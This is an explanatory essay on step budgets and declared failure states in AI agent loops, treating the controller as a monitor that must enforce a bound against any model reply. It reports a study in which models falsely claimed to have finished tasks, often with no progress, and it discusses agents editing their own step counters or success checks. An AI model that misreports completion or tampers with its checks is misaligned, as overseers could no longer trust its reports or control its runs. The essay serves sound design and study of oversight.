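# Step Budgets and Declared Failure States in AI Agent Loops

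## Why an agent loop cannot promise eventual success

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system, a database or an email account. It runs in an agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, ordinary code executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. If the model may reply with anything, nobody can prove that the loop will ever finish its task. A builder can prove a weaker property, called the bounded guarantee, which is that the loop will either succeed or stop in a declared failure state within a fixed number of steps. That number is the step budget. A declared failure is an ending other than success that the builder lists before the run and the system reports with a reason.

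### The model and the controller

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The reply contains either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

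The model produces replies. The controller, which is ordinary deterministic code, does everything else, including running the loop, counting the steps and deciding when to stop. (Bolin calls it the "harness".) An engineer can read the controller line by line and work out what it will do with any reply, but nobody can work out what the model will do in this way. Most of what follows results from this difference.

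A step is one pass of the loop, meaning one model reply and the actions it triggers. GitHub, in its developer documentation, and Anthropic, in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents), call this a "turn". Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Turn limits in different products may therefore count different things.

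Suppose a customer complains about an overcharge, and a company's billing agent must find the error on the invoice, issue a credit for the difference and notify the customer. The agent has tools for reading invoices and contracts, issuing credits and sending email, and a budget of 12 steps. It could finish in perhaps five steps by reading the invoice, reading the contract, issuing the credit, sending the email and replying with a closing message, but the loop does not require the model to take that route.

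Without a budget, the model's output alone determines when the loop ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, a loop without limits runs until Claude, the company's model, finishes on its own, which can take a long time on open-ended requests. The documentation calls a budget "a good default for production agents". *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a survey in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of the plain loop. That figure describes how the projects organise their control flow and doesn't show how many of them set a limit.

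Some agent loops have no effective limit on how long they run. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that looks for such loops in an agent's source code. In one case, a model wrapper in a project called bisheng, the loop continues as long as the model's reply gives "tool calls" as the reason it finished. Each time the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and its result to the message history and sends the longer history back, with no cap on calls and no timeout. Across 6,549 repositories, the tool reported 74 such failures, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is under one per cent of the repositories, but it is best read as a minimum, because the reviewers checked only what the tool flagged and the tool looks only for faults visible in the structure of the code.

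### Safety and liveness

Working out what a loop can promise requires a way to describe everything it might do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which each state results from a single action in the previous state. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. For the billing agent, a state would record the conversation so far, the contents of the billing system and the number of steps taken. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it could produce is in the set.

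Eight years earlier, Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, had sorted such properties into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a cash machine never pays out before the customer has entered a PIN. If the machine breaks it, the bank can find the exact moment on the security tape. The software newsletter Computer Things illustrates liveness with a library where anyone who requests a book eventually gets a chance to borrow it. A reader who has waited six years cannot show that the library has broken its word, because the book could still come tomorrow.

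Alpern and Schneider made the difference exact:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch, whatever happened in it, has some continuation that puts the whole run in P. In their words, "no partial execution is irremediable".

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that seems to be neither can be split into one of each. For example, "The agent corrects the invoice properly" combines the safety property that it never credits a wrong amount with the liveness property that it eventually finishes. Neither property is much use alone. As Computer Things observes, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, and a billing agent that never touches the billing system will never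 credit a wrong amount.

Alpern and Schneider give termination, the requirement that a program does not run forever, as an example of a liveness property. "The task is eventually completed" is also a liveness property.

### The adversarial model assumption

A proof about every possible run must cover every reply the model might give. For most software components, a specification defines the possible outputs. A sorting routine, for example, returns the items it received in sorted order, and a programmer can rely on that without reading its code.

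No specification of a language model's outputs can guarantee that an agent loop will eventually succeed. A vendor can promise the form of a reply, for example that a tool call will parse, but not that the call will be the right one or that it will bring the invoice closer to being corrected. The reply is computed from billions of trained weights that nobody can read as rules, and it depends on a prompt full of text the builder has never seen, including whatever the customer wrote. Vendors also replace their models, so even a careful description of how one model behaves may not hold for the next version.

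So a verifier adopts the adversarial model assumption: the model may return any output, including the worst one for the property under proof. "Adversarial" doesn't imply malice. It means that the proof must cover every possible reply, so a property proved this way also holds for replies from future models. The theory of concurrent systems has long used the same approach, which its literature calls demonic choice. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, van Glabbeek (2019) argues that when a system's description leaves a choice open, one should treat the choice as coming from some part of the environment "outside our grasp", which might always choose badly.

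For agents, the demon can also be a person. In Hou and colleagues' threat model, an outsider who cannot change the code can still write a document, ticket or web page that leads the agent to repeat its tool calls.

The assumption discards everything people know about a model's usual competence, so the proof ignores the record of an agent that has corrected 99 invoices out of 100. This is right for a worst-case guarantee, but it would be absurd for a forecast of how often the agent will succeed.

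The property "the invoice is eventually corrected" does not hold for such a model. Without a step budget, the model can answer every prompt with a request to read the contract again. Each time, the controller reads the contract, appends the text and queries the model again. No state in this run contains a credit, so the run never reaches completion, and one such run is enough to disprove the property.

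An observer watching the run at step 40, or at step 40,000, cannot say that the promise has been broken, because the next reply could still issue the credit and the one after it could notify the customer. However long she waits, she will not see a violation by Alpern and Schneider's definition. The promise is false of this system, but nobody could prove that from a log, so a customer who had accepted it as a contract term could never establish a breach. Filtering out identical calls would not make the promise true, because the model could keep making different requests that each look sensible, such as checking last month's invoice, then an exchange rate, then the customer's first email.

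An agent loop can keep running even when the conversation grows too long for the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. The prompt grows with every step, but Bolin explains that Codex automatically compacts a conversation that has grown too long, replacing it with a shorter list of items from which the agent continues. Anthropic's kit does much the same. When money or patience runs out, the loop stops at whatever step it has reached, perhaps after issuing the credit but before telling the customer.

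### What a fairness assumption buys

One accepted way to recover the liveness proof is to assume fairness, which means that a model with infinitely many chances to make progress eventually makes some. The billing agent has three pieces of work. While any of them is unfinished, some reply from the model would advance it, so under this assumption the model eventually gives such a reply. If finished work stays finished, the same argument applies to each piece in turn, and the invoice is eventually corrected.

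Such an assumption is legitimate, and Lamport already needed a similar one in his 1977 paper. In his example, one process fills a buffer and another empties it. Executions that always run the same process "must be disallowed to prove liveness properties", he notes, but they make no difference to safety. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport still uses fairness assumptions about an algorithm's steps to express what it must eventually do.

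Van Glabbeek distrusts fairness assumptions but accepts that they are sometimes indispensable. He gives the example of a protocol that resends lost messages over an unreliable channel. No protocol can deliver anything if the channel loses every message, so engineers must assume that it doesn't in order to check whether the protocol's own logic is sound. Fairness assumptions can help check agents in the same way. Suppose the billing agent could not finish even with a cooperative model, for example because it lacks permission to issue credits. Trying to prove under a fairness assumption that the agent eventually finishes will expose that fault, which is worth finding before discussing budgets.

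Fairness is much weaker as a promise to a customer. Van Glabbeek imagines Bob, who keeps phoning Alice. She could pick up at any moment, so every standard notion of fairness implies that she eventually will, but she may never answer because she has broken up with him. He concludes that such assumptions are "by default" unwarranted. Similarly, a model that has misread the contract may find no overcharge to credit and never call the credit tool, even though the tool is available for as long as the loop runs.

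The usual argument for eventual success is that the model has some chance of making progress at each step, and over enough steps even a small chance becomes a certainty. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theorem for a four-stage pipeline in which a language model writes code and a verification tool checks it. Each try moves the work to the next stage with probability δ and otherwise repeats the current stage. For any δ above zero, the pipeline finishes with probability 1, taking an average of 1/δ tries per stage and 4/δ in total.

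The mathematics is sound, but it does not guarantee that a run will finish within a set number of tries. The figure 4/δ is an average, although Dantas and colleagues present it as a worst-case ceiling for planning. When δ is one half, the average is eight tries, but about 7 in 100 runs will still be unfinished after 12. All 90,000 trials by Dantas and colleagues reached verification, but these were simulations that drew their outcomes from the same probability model, so they confirm the arithmetic and cannot show whether a real model has a fixed δ. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of constant performance "is often violated in practice" and propose monitoring the success rate for drift.

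The theorem no longer guarantees eventual success if the chance of success can drift from one try to the next. As van Glabbeek points out, that chance can stay positive at every try but shrink so fast that the probability of ever succeeding remains below 1. Suppose the chance of finishing is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability of never finishing is then (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …, which equals 1/2. There is some reason to expect a decline of this sort in agent loops, though not this particular one. Each failed step is added to the prompt for the next, so the tries are not independent, and a model that has misread the contract keeps working from a record that contains its misreading.

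Testing cannot establish whether a model is fair, because every test has to end. It measures only how often the agent succeeded within some number of steps on some set of tasks. A model that succeeds in a thousand runs may still stall forever on the next invoice. Even a thousand stalled runs would not refute fairness, because each might have finished if the tester had waited. Fairness is itself a liveness property, so the observer has the same problem she had at step 40,000, which is that no finite number of steps can rule it out.

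### A promise with a date on it

The library could fix its promise by adding a deadline. "You will get the book within thirty days" is a safety property, because a reader without the book on day 31 can prove the library broke its promise. But the library may be unable to keep that promise, because it doesn't control when other readers return books. It can keep the promise "Within thirty days you will get either the book or a letter explaining why not" however other readers behave, because it controls its own mail.

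*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) makes the same trade for a loop that revises drafts. The paper drops an earlier claim of contraction, roughly that the drafts draw closer together from round to round, and keeps a weaker version as a conjecture to measure. It does prove that the loop halts within a fixed maximum number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, even a "possibly adversarial" one. The stopping rule can end the loop earlier based on signals computed from the drafts, but the proof relies only on a round counter that rises by one each round and a failsafe clause that stops the loop at the maximum regardless of those signals.

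One assumption is still necessary, which *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) calls progress. The paper says that no interesting liveness property holds without it. For the agent loop, progress means that the controller executes its next instruction whenever it has one. This is an assumption about ordinary code and the machine that runs it, which engineers know how to inspect and test, and it does not depend on what the model does.

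The new promise is also much weaker than the old one. An adversarial model can still make every run fail, and a controller that gave up at the first step would technically keep the promise. A run also can't count as successful just because the model reports success, since models misjudge whether they have finished. In return for the weaker promise, the customer and the company get one whose breach anyone can see in the log, as a run that exceeded its step budget or ended in an undeclared state. The billing agent's promise is that within 12 steps, either the invoice is right and the customer knows it, or the agent has stopped in one of the failure states its builders listed beforehand and has reported which one and why.

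## Stating the guarantee and proving it

To prove that a controller keeps the billing agent's promise, we need to state the promise more exactly, because even "within 12 steps" can be read in more than one way. In the exact version, a run counts as successful only if its result passes the success check, a test which the model cannot edit.

### The property in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for claims about sequences of states. Two of its operators are enough here: □ means "at every point from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later point". Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, use a version that can attach a limit to an operator, so that ◇≤3 means "within three time units". One of their example policies requires a system to answer every request with a delivery within three time units, unless the system has stopped in the meantime.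 The bounded guarantee has much the same shape, except that the limit counts steps:

□ (start → ◇≤N (success ∨ F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ))

The arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". N is the step budget, which is 12 for the billing agent, and F₁ to Fₘ are the declared failures. F₁ might be "the step budget ran out" and F₂ "the billing system refused the credit". The □ at the front makes the guarantee apply to each successive run the agent handles.

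In the formula, state 0 is the system when the run starts, and state i is the system after i complete steps. A step includes whatever the controller does at the end of it, such as running the success check or declaring a failure. A run therefore satisfies the guarantee if the agent corrects the invoice in step 12 and then passes the check, or if the controller declares failure at the end of step 12. Once a run has ended, its state does not change until another run starts.

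Bhardwaj and colleagues came across a case where this mattered. When their controller detects, just before starting another attempt, that the budget has run out, it writes one more row to the log. A run with a limit of ten attempts therefore left eleven rows. Anyone counting rows would have concluded that the run had exceeded its limit, although the agent had made only ten attempts. Each row now records whether the agent did any work.

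### Three promises compared

A builder could promise eventual success, success within N steps, or success or declared failure within N steps.

| Promise | Formula | Kind | What shows a breach | Can the controller enforce it against any model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual success | □ (start → ◇ success) | Liveness | No finite log can | No |
| Success within N | □ (start → ◇≤N success) | Safety | N steps without success | No, because the model can stall |
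| Success or declared failure within N | □ (start → ◇≤N (success ∨ F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ)) | Safety | N steps without an end state | Yes, because the controller can declare failure itself |

The bounded guarantee is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because every history that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. If a history violates the formula, a run starts at some state i, and none of the states from i to i + N is a success or a listed failure. The prefix ending at state i + N is finite and already contains the violation. Later states cannot change the states in that prefix, so no continuation makes the formula true.

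The billing agent has violated the guarantee if the log shows 13 states, from the start of the run to the end of step 12, and none of them is an end state. An auditor who finds this doesn't need to read the rest of the log.

The same argument, with the failures left out, shows that "success within N" is also a safety property. It doesn't work for eventual success, because there is no point in a run after which success can be ruled out.

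### How deadlines came to count as safety

Computer scientists had noticed for some time that the division into safety and liveness worked poorly for properties with deadlines. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) attributed this to the passage of time. He wrote that a promise that something good will happen within a certain time has "many characteristics of safety". He solved the problem by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as that time keeps advancing.

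The condition matters for agents too. Suppose the billing agent's seventh step never finishes because a call to the billing system hangs. The run never ends, but its log will never contain 12 complete steps, and an observer cannot rule out that step 7 will finish in another minute. The proof above left out this case because it treated a run as a sequence of completed steps. Strictly, then, the bounded guarantee is a safety property relative to the condition that every step finishes. That condition combines the progress assumption about the controller with the assumption that every call it makes returns.

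Lampson (2021) argues in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* that "eventually" is not very useful because people care about getting a result within two seconds, which is a safety property. He adds that a proof of liveness often works by counting steps or loop iterations, and so contains the proof of a time bound. An engineer who proves in this way that a loop ends can therefore also guarantee a maximum number of iterations.

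### A game between the controller and the model

The controller can enforce one of the two promises with a deadline but not the other. Treating a run as a game in which the model and the controller take turns helps explain why. On its turn, the model can produce any reply. The controller then carries out the reply, runs the success check, and either queries the model again or ends the run. The controller wins if the run satisfies the property, and it can enforce the property if it has a strategy that wins against every possible series of replies.

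The first game is for "success within 12". The model requests to read the contract and repeats the request in every remaining step. After step 12, the controller can query the model again, but that is too late. It can declare failure, which doesn't satisfy this property, and it cannot declare success because the check has not passed. The controller therefore has no winning move, and it had none earlier because only the model's replies could have advanced the work. The company needs the agent because ordinary code cannot find and correct the overcharge by itself.

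Adding declared failure to the property lets the controller win every time, even though the model can still do everything it could before. The controller counts the steps and, if the run is still open after step 12, declares that the budget ran out. It can do this whatever the model has replied.

Schneider (2000) found the same boundary in security research. *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a policy, and proves that they can enforce only safety properties. It also shows that they cannot enforce every safety property. One example is a limit on how many seconds anyone may be denied a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this limit by halting the program, because time keeps passing. It can enforce a limit counted in execution steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

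Basin and colleagues generalized this observation into a theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can watch the clock and block logins during that time. Their delivery rule is not enforceable, even though it excuses a system that stops. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies, so the monitor may not interrupt it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

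In an agent loop, the controller can limit the number of steps. Step 13 can begin only if the controller queries the model a thirteenth time, so the controller can prevent it by not making that query. It has no such control over elapsed time, which is one reason to state the guarantee in steps and treat any promise about time separately.

Schneider also considered a gentler response, in which the monitor notifies the program of the violation and lets it try a different step. This works for some policies, but he says it doesn't work for the waiting limit in steps. Asking the model to wrap up once the budget is exhausted also fails, because an adversarial model can respond by reading the contract again. The controller may send this request earlier, within the budget, but it has to end the loop itself at step 12.

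The billing agent's customer was promised more than a halt. Under Schneider's rules, a program that halts has violated nothing. In one of his examples, the policy is that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this policy, but a seller who takes the money and then stops altogether has complied with it. In the same sense, a controller could "enforce" success within 12 steps by killing the process just in time, leaving the customer with neither a credit nor an explanation.

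The bounded guarantee closes that loophole by requiring an end state. If a process dies silently, its run has no end state, which breaches the guarantee. The controller must therefore be able to insert a declared failure into the run as well as cut it short. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes monitors with this power, which can insert actions on a program's behalf and suppress dangerous ones.

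### The loop and its termination proof

The winning strategy fits in nine lines of code. This version has two declared failures and runs the success check after every step.

```
k = 0
while k < N:
    k = k + 1
    reply = query_model(history)
    result = execute(reply)
    history = history + [reply, result]
    if success_check():         return SUCCESS
    if credit_refused(result):  return FAILED_CREDIT_REFUSED
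return FAILED_BUDGET_SPENT
```

The proof tracks N − k, the number of steps left, which starts at N. The controller enters the loop only while at least one step is left, and each pass lowers the number by exactly one, because no other line changes k or N. If N is 12, the number reaches zero after 12 passes. The test in the second line then fails, and the last line ends the run. The two returns inside the loop can only end it sooner. Every exit returns either success or a listed failure, so each run reaches an end state within N steps.

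The controller lowers the number of steps left regardless of what the model's replies contain, so this proof holds under the adversarial model assumption. A proof that tracked the amount of unfinished work would not hold, because only the model's replies can reduce that amount.

The proof does depend on four assumptions about the code around the model, and an engineer has to check each one in the real system:

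- Every call returns. If the billing system hangs in step 7, N − k stays at 5 and the proof has nothing more to offer, so something outside these nine lines must cut the call off.
- The model cannot write k, N or the code that compares them. Schneider sets the same requirement for his monitors, whose state the monitored program must not be able to change. An agent with a command line fails this test if the controller keeps its count in a file that the agent can edit. The count must also cover every step, so a helper function that queries the model outside the loop breaks the guarantee too.
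- The limit check is unconditional. No setting switches it off, and no reply earns an exemption, such as "one more step if the model reports that it is nearly done".
- End states are final. After the controller has returned, nothing reopens the run with k back at zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show what happens without the last assumption. An earlier proposal for scheduling agents, the Graph Harness, proved termination by assuming that nothing can change a finished task. Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped that premise because they wanted later failures to be able to send finished work back for repair. Two tasks could then keep reopening each other, even though each task's own allowance appeared intact. The researchers recover the proof by capping the total number of repairs in a run.

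### The same theorem in two preprints

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove essentially the result above for a single loop (Theorem 5.1). Their loop runs a worker, which is any procedure that changes files, and then a "gate", which checks the files. By the theorem, for any worker, gate and declared maximum, the loop stops after at most that many attempts, provided each call to the worker and the gate terminates. The proof shows by induction that the counter equals t after t passes, which is the N − k argument counting up instead of down.

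The theorem counts attempts at the whole task, each of which may contain many steps. It also assumes that each call to the worker terminates. If the worker is itself an agent loop, the builder has to prove that assumption for the inner loop. A limit of ten attempts limits the total number of steps only if each attempt has its own step limit.

The researchers also tested whether their controller behaved as the arithmetic predicted. They gave it a job with between 1 and 16 defective records, a worker that repaired one record per attempt, and a limit of ten attempts. In all nine configurations, the worker made exactly the predicted number of attempts. With 12 and 16 defective records, the controller stopped after ten attempts and reported that it had halted without success. Because the worker was a simple deterministic program, the result is evidence about the controller but is not evidence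 of any model's ability.

Theorem 1 of *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* is the halting proof already described, which relies on a round counter and a failsafe clause. The paper calls its theory "machine-checked", meaning that a suite of executable tests accompanies the proofs, which is a weaker standard than formal verification.

The paper's code shows why the "unconditional" assumption is worth checking line by line. In the simplified listing of the stopping rule, the first clause returns "continue" in round 1, before control reaches the failsafe. With a maximum of one round, the rule would therefore return "continue" at the limit, which contradicts the proof. The run would still end on time, because the surrounding loop has its own count up to the maximum, but the stopping rule would provide no reason to report. This flaw is small, since nobody is likely to run a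 revision loop for a single round, but a reader could easily miss it because a comment beside the failsafe describes it as impossible to disable.

Both theorems are elementary: a loop with a counter stops. The useful part of each paper is its explicit list of conditions, because a real system that exceeds its bound will almost certainly have violated one of them.

### A fixed number and "some bound exists"

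A vendor might promise only that every run has some limit, without naming it. For a single run, this is no stronger than promising that the run will eventually end, because any run that ends does so after some number of steps. An observer who sees the run still going at step 40,000 can rule out every smaller limit but no larger one.

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) makes the difference between a fixed bound and an eventual guarantee precise with a "ghost monitor", which watches a run and tracks which values of a measurement are still possible. Suppose the measurement is the longest time any request waits. If the claim "at most 12 ticks" is false, the monitor can reject it after a finite number of observations, as soon as one wait exceeds 12 ticks. The same is true of any other fixed bound. But the monitor can never reject the claim that every request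 eventually gets an answer.

Averages are no better in this respect. In the same paper, no finite observation can refute any claim about the long-run average waiting time, whether the claim is "at most v" or "at least v", since later requests can always pull the average back. "Our agent takes five steps on average" is therefore not a promise that one customer's log could show to be broken. (An average over a stated month would be checkable.)

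The vendor might mean something stronger, that a single unnamed limit covers every run the agent could produce. This is a property of the whole set of possible runs, not of any individual run. A run of 50 steps is compatible with it, and so is a run of 5,000. A system that can produce runs of every length breaks the promise, even though each run ends. Schneider points out that some security policies have this form, his main example being restrictions on information flow, and that a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot enforce them exactly.

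N can differ between tasks. The company could allow 12 steps for an invoice with three lines and 60 for one with three hundred. But the controller has to set N before the first step, and nothing may raise it afterwards. If the controller granted five more steps whenever the model requested them, the run would have a finite limit at every moment, but an adversarial model could still keep it going forever by repeating the request. The proof would fail because N − k could then increase.

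### Ruling out the loop that always fails

A system can satisfy the formula, like any safety property, without doing anything useful. For example, a controller whose only line is `return FAILED_BUDGET_SPENT` satisfies it without ever querying the model.

Schneider observes that a monitor can forbid more than it has to without breaking a safety policy, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits no runs at all. The literature on monitors therefore also requires that a monitor not terminate runs that comply with the policy. Basin and colleagues call this requirement transparency, and they use "soundness" for the first requirement, that the monitor must prevent runs that break the policy.

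For an agent loop, three conditions do the work of transparency:

- If the success check passes by step N while the run is still open, the run must end as a success.
- The controller may declare failure only for a reason on the list, and every reason on the list must be a condition that code can test.
- The reason it reports must be the one that actually stopped the run.

With these in place, the one-line controller breaks the third condition, because the budget has not run out at step 0. It also cannot report a refused credit, because nobody has tried to issue one. Since it has no true reason for failure to report, it must query the model and continue.

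The controller still has a winning strategy under these conditions. If the check has not passed by the end of step 12, "the step budget ran out" is on the list and is true, so the controller can still end the run legitimately whatever the model has done. Each condition is a safety property, because any violation of it is in the record when the run ends, so adding the conditions doesn't change the kind of guarantee this is. Schneider shows that monitors for separate policies combine into one that enforces them all.

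Anyone evaluating a system should read its list of failure reasons with some suspicion. A builder who includes "the agent was unable to proceed" without a test for whether that is true has allowed the one-line controller again, because the agent can give that reason at any step. Even if every reason is tested, an agent can still fail on every invoice it receives.

In code, the first condition depends mostly on the order of the lines. The loop above runs the success check before it tests k against N again, so an invoice corrected in step 12 counts as a success. If a programmer moved the budget test ahead of the success check, the same invoice would count as a failure, and the customer would receive both a credit and a message that the agent had failed to issue one.

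The third condition is easy to break by accident. An earlier version of the draft-revising loop in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* used one piece of code to decide when to stop and another to work out the reason afterwards. The two tested the possible reasons in different orders, so the reported reason could differ from the real one. In the current version a single function does both jobs, so the reason reported after a run equals the reason that stopped it, which is the paper's Lemma 2. The nine-line loop gets the same result more simply, because each return statement both ends the run and gives the reason.

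## Naming the end states and deciding who may declare success

The nine-line loop can end in three ways: success, a refused credit or a spent budget. A real controller's run can also end when an operator presses a stop button, the success check crashes or the agent overwrites a file it should never have touched. The builder has to name each of these endings before the run.

### Five outcomes, of which four are endings

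Bhardwaj and colleagues sort runs into five outcomes:

- DONE: the success check passed.
- HALT: the budget ran out and the check had not passed.
- PAUSE: the run is waiting for a person's approval.
- KILLED: an operator used the kill switch.
- ERROR: the check could not reach a verdict.

Only DONE indicates how much of the work was completed. A billing run that ends in HALT may have issued the credit in step 11 and run out of steps before sending the email. A message telling the customer that the company hasn't corrected the invoice could therefore be false.

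HALT and ERROR look the same to the customer, who gets no confirmation in either case, but the operator should respond to them differently. After a HALT, the agent has used all its steps and its work still fails the check. The operator can finish the job by hand or start a new run with more steps. After an ERROR, nobody knows whether the work is good, and more steps cannot help because the check itself is broken. The operator should repair the check and run it on the existing result. Running the agent again first might credit the customer twice.

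Bhardwaj and colleagues nearly published a false result because they misread a HALT. They gave the same four tasks to four commercial agents. Three agents succeeded on their first attempt at every task, while the fourth ended every task in HALT at the attempt limit. The researchers had misconfigured that agent by starting it without permission to write files, and it also worked in a separate directory that the check never reads. The HALT label was correct by definition, since the check had run and rejected an unchanged folder. In another case, a missing environment variable made the agent program exit at once, and the log showed four failed attempts although the agent had done nothing. A builder can catch such cases by giving "the agent never did any work" its own state and its own test, such as whether the run had no successful tool calls.

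PAUSE is not yet an end state, because end states are final and an approval immediately takes a run out of PAUSE. The paper's definition lists PAUSE among the states in which a loop terminates, but a later passage explains that a run waiting for a person does not terminate and that no declared budget could force it to. A billing run that waits for a manager in step 7 may never complete that step, just like a run with a hung call. PAUSE meets the termination guarantee only if the controller gives the person a deadline and moves the run to a real end state when the deadline passes.

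### A complete list without overlaps

To make the list complete, the builder can mark every line of the controller's code where a run can leave the loop and assign each line a state. One further state covers any software error that the others do not. This state does not let the controller end a run arbitrarily, because code can test whether the controller has caught an error for which it has no rule.

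Two exits should share a state only if the operator would respond to both the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues' list of states breaks this rule. Their published procedure also returns HALT when the last few attempts made no progress, and KILLED when the agent has altered a protected file. An operator who sees only KILLED cannot tell whether a colleague stopped the agent or the agent tampered with its own check.

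Triggers can also coincide, as when someone presses stop during step 12 just as the budget runs out. The controller therefore needs to test for them in a fixed order and report the first that applies. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* does this for four stopping reasons: a critic's approval, drafts that have stopped changing, a quality score that has stopped rising, and the round limit. In one of its examples, by round 4 the drafts had barely changed for two rounds and the quality score had slipped from 0.64 to 0.62. The loop reported that the drafts had stopped changing, because that test comes before the one for the quality score.

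For the billing agent, the list might look like this, in the order in which the controller tests the states:

| End state | Trigger | Message to the customer | Operator's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECTED_FILE_CHANGED | The agent altered a file that only the company may edit | "We have stopped automatic work on your invoice. A colleague will take over." | Keep the log and treat the run as a security incident |
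| SUCCESS | The success check passes | "We have credited the overcharge to your account." | None |
| CHECK_UNABLE | The check cannot read something it needs, such as the price list | "We cannot yet confirm that your invoice is right." | Repair the check, then run it on the existing result |
| CREDIT_REFUSED | The billing system returns a permanent refusal | "Our system did not accept the credit. A colleague will review it." | Fix the permission or the credit limit, since more steps will not help |
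| STOPPED_BY_OPERATOR | Someone pressed stop | "We have stopped automatic work on your invoice. A colleague will take over." | Find out why, then finish by hand |
| BUDGET_SPENT | Step 12 ended and no earlier row applied | "We have not finished checking your invoice. A colleague will complete it." | See whether the credit went out, then finish by hand or start a new run |
| CONTROLLER_FAULT | The controller caught an error that no other row covers | "A technical fault interrupted our work on your invoice." | Fix the controller and see what the agent had already done |

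Only the failure message for CREDIT_REFUSED indicates whether the credit was issued, because the other failure states can occur either way. If the controller can look this up in the billing system, it should add the answer to the message.

### Why the model's "finished" does not count

A plain agent loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. This reply shows only that the model has stopped requesting actions, not that the invoice is right. An adversarial model could send its closing message in step 1. Real models also misjudge whether they have finished, taking unfinished work to be complete or finished work to be incomplete.

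Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured this in simulated homes. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object or reporting whether an appliance was on. The models received only first-person images, with no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. The simulator tracked the true state of the home, so the researchers could score separately whether a model had reached the goal and whether it had also reported correctly.

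Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of tasks respectively. Their scores fell to 37.1 and 17.4 per cent when only tasks that also ended with a correct report counted. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to move around the house.

Other models made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9 per cent of its tasks with a report that did not match the true state, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0 per cent. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, did so in 24.6 per cent. Across the ten models studied in detail, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress towards the goal. The models may have misjudged the situation, or may have used the report simply to end the task. The experiment cannot separate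 these explanations, but a controller that trusted the report would be wrong either way.

Helping the models carry out the task did not reliably fix their reports. When Chen and colleagues added signals for being too far from an object and for a blocked path, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points. But its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

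These rates are a poor guide to how a billing agent would perform, because it receives a response from the billing system after every call. The experiment withheld that kind of feedback, and newer models may also do better. But the study is good evidence that doing a task and knowing that it is done are separate abilities, so a builder cannot infer the second from the first.

A controller that runs the success check itself after every step handles both mistakes. If the model corrects the invoice but doesn't report success, the check still passes and the run ends. If the model reports success too early, the controller ignores the report.

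Some current software still relies on the agent's own claim that it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an agent harness, published by DeepSeek in August 2026, whose documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration" and states that no independent evaluator confirms it. The harness does check the source of a declaration, accepting it only with confirmed human input or from the current round of work. This prevents a stray process from closing the task, but an authorized agent can still be wrong about whether the task is complete.

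The controller can still treat the model's "finished" as a request to run the success check, which is useful when the check is too slow or expensive to run after every step. It must also run the check after step 12, in case the model never claims to be finished. If the work fails the check, the controller adds the reason to the history and the run continues with any remaining steps.

### A success check with three verdicts

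Bhardwaj and colleagues set three conditions for an independent check. The check must be separate from the agent, it must read the result rather than the agent's account of it, and the agent must not be able to change its code. A validation step in the same repository as the work usually meets only the first condition, because one commit can change both the work and the test that checks it.

For the billing agent, the check could be a program that reads the contract and the invoice from the company's systems, calculates what the customer owed, and compares the credit with the difference between that amount and the invoice. It would then look in the mail server's log for the message to the customer, and would never read the agent's closing message.

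The check returns pass, reject or unable to judge. A reject sends the agent back to work if it has steps left, while "unable to judge" ends the run in CHECK_UNABLE. Choosing between these two verdicts is difficult. Suppose the check cannot parse a file. If the agent wrote the file, it should get the error message and another try. If the file is the check's own price list, which the agent may not edit, another try is pointless. The error can be identical in both cases, so its severity doesn't show which verdict is right.

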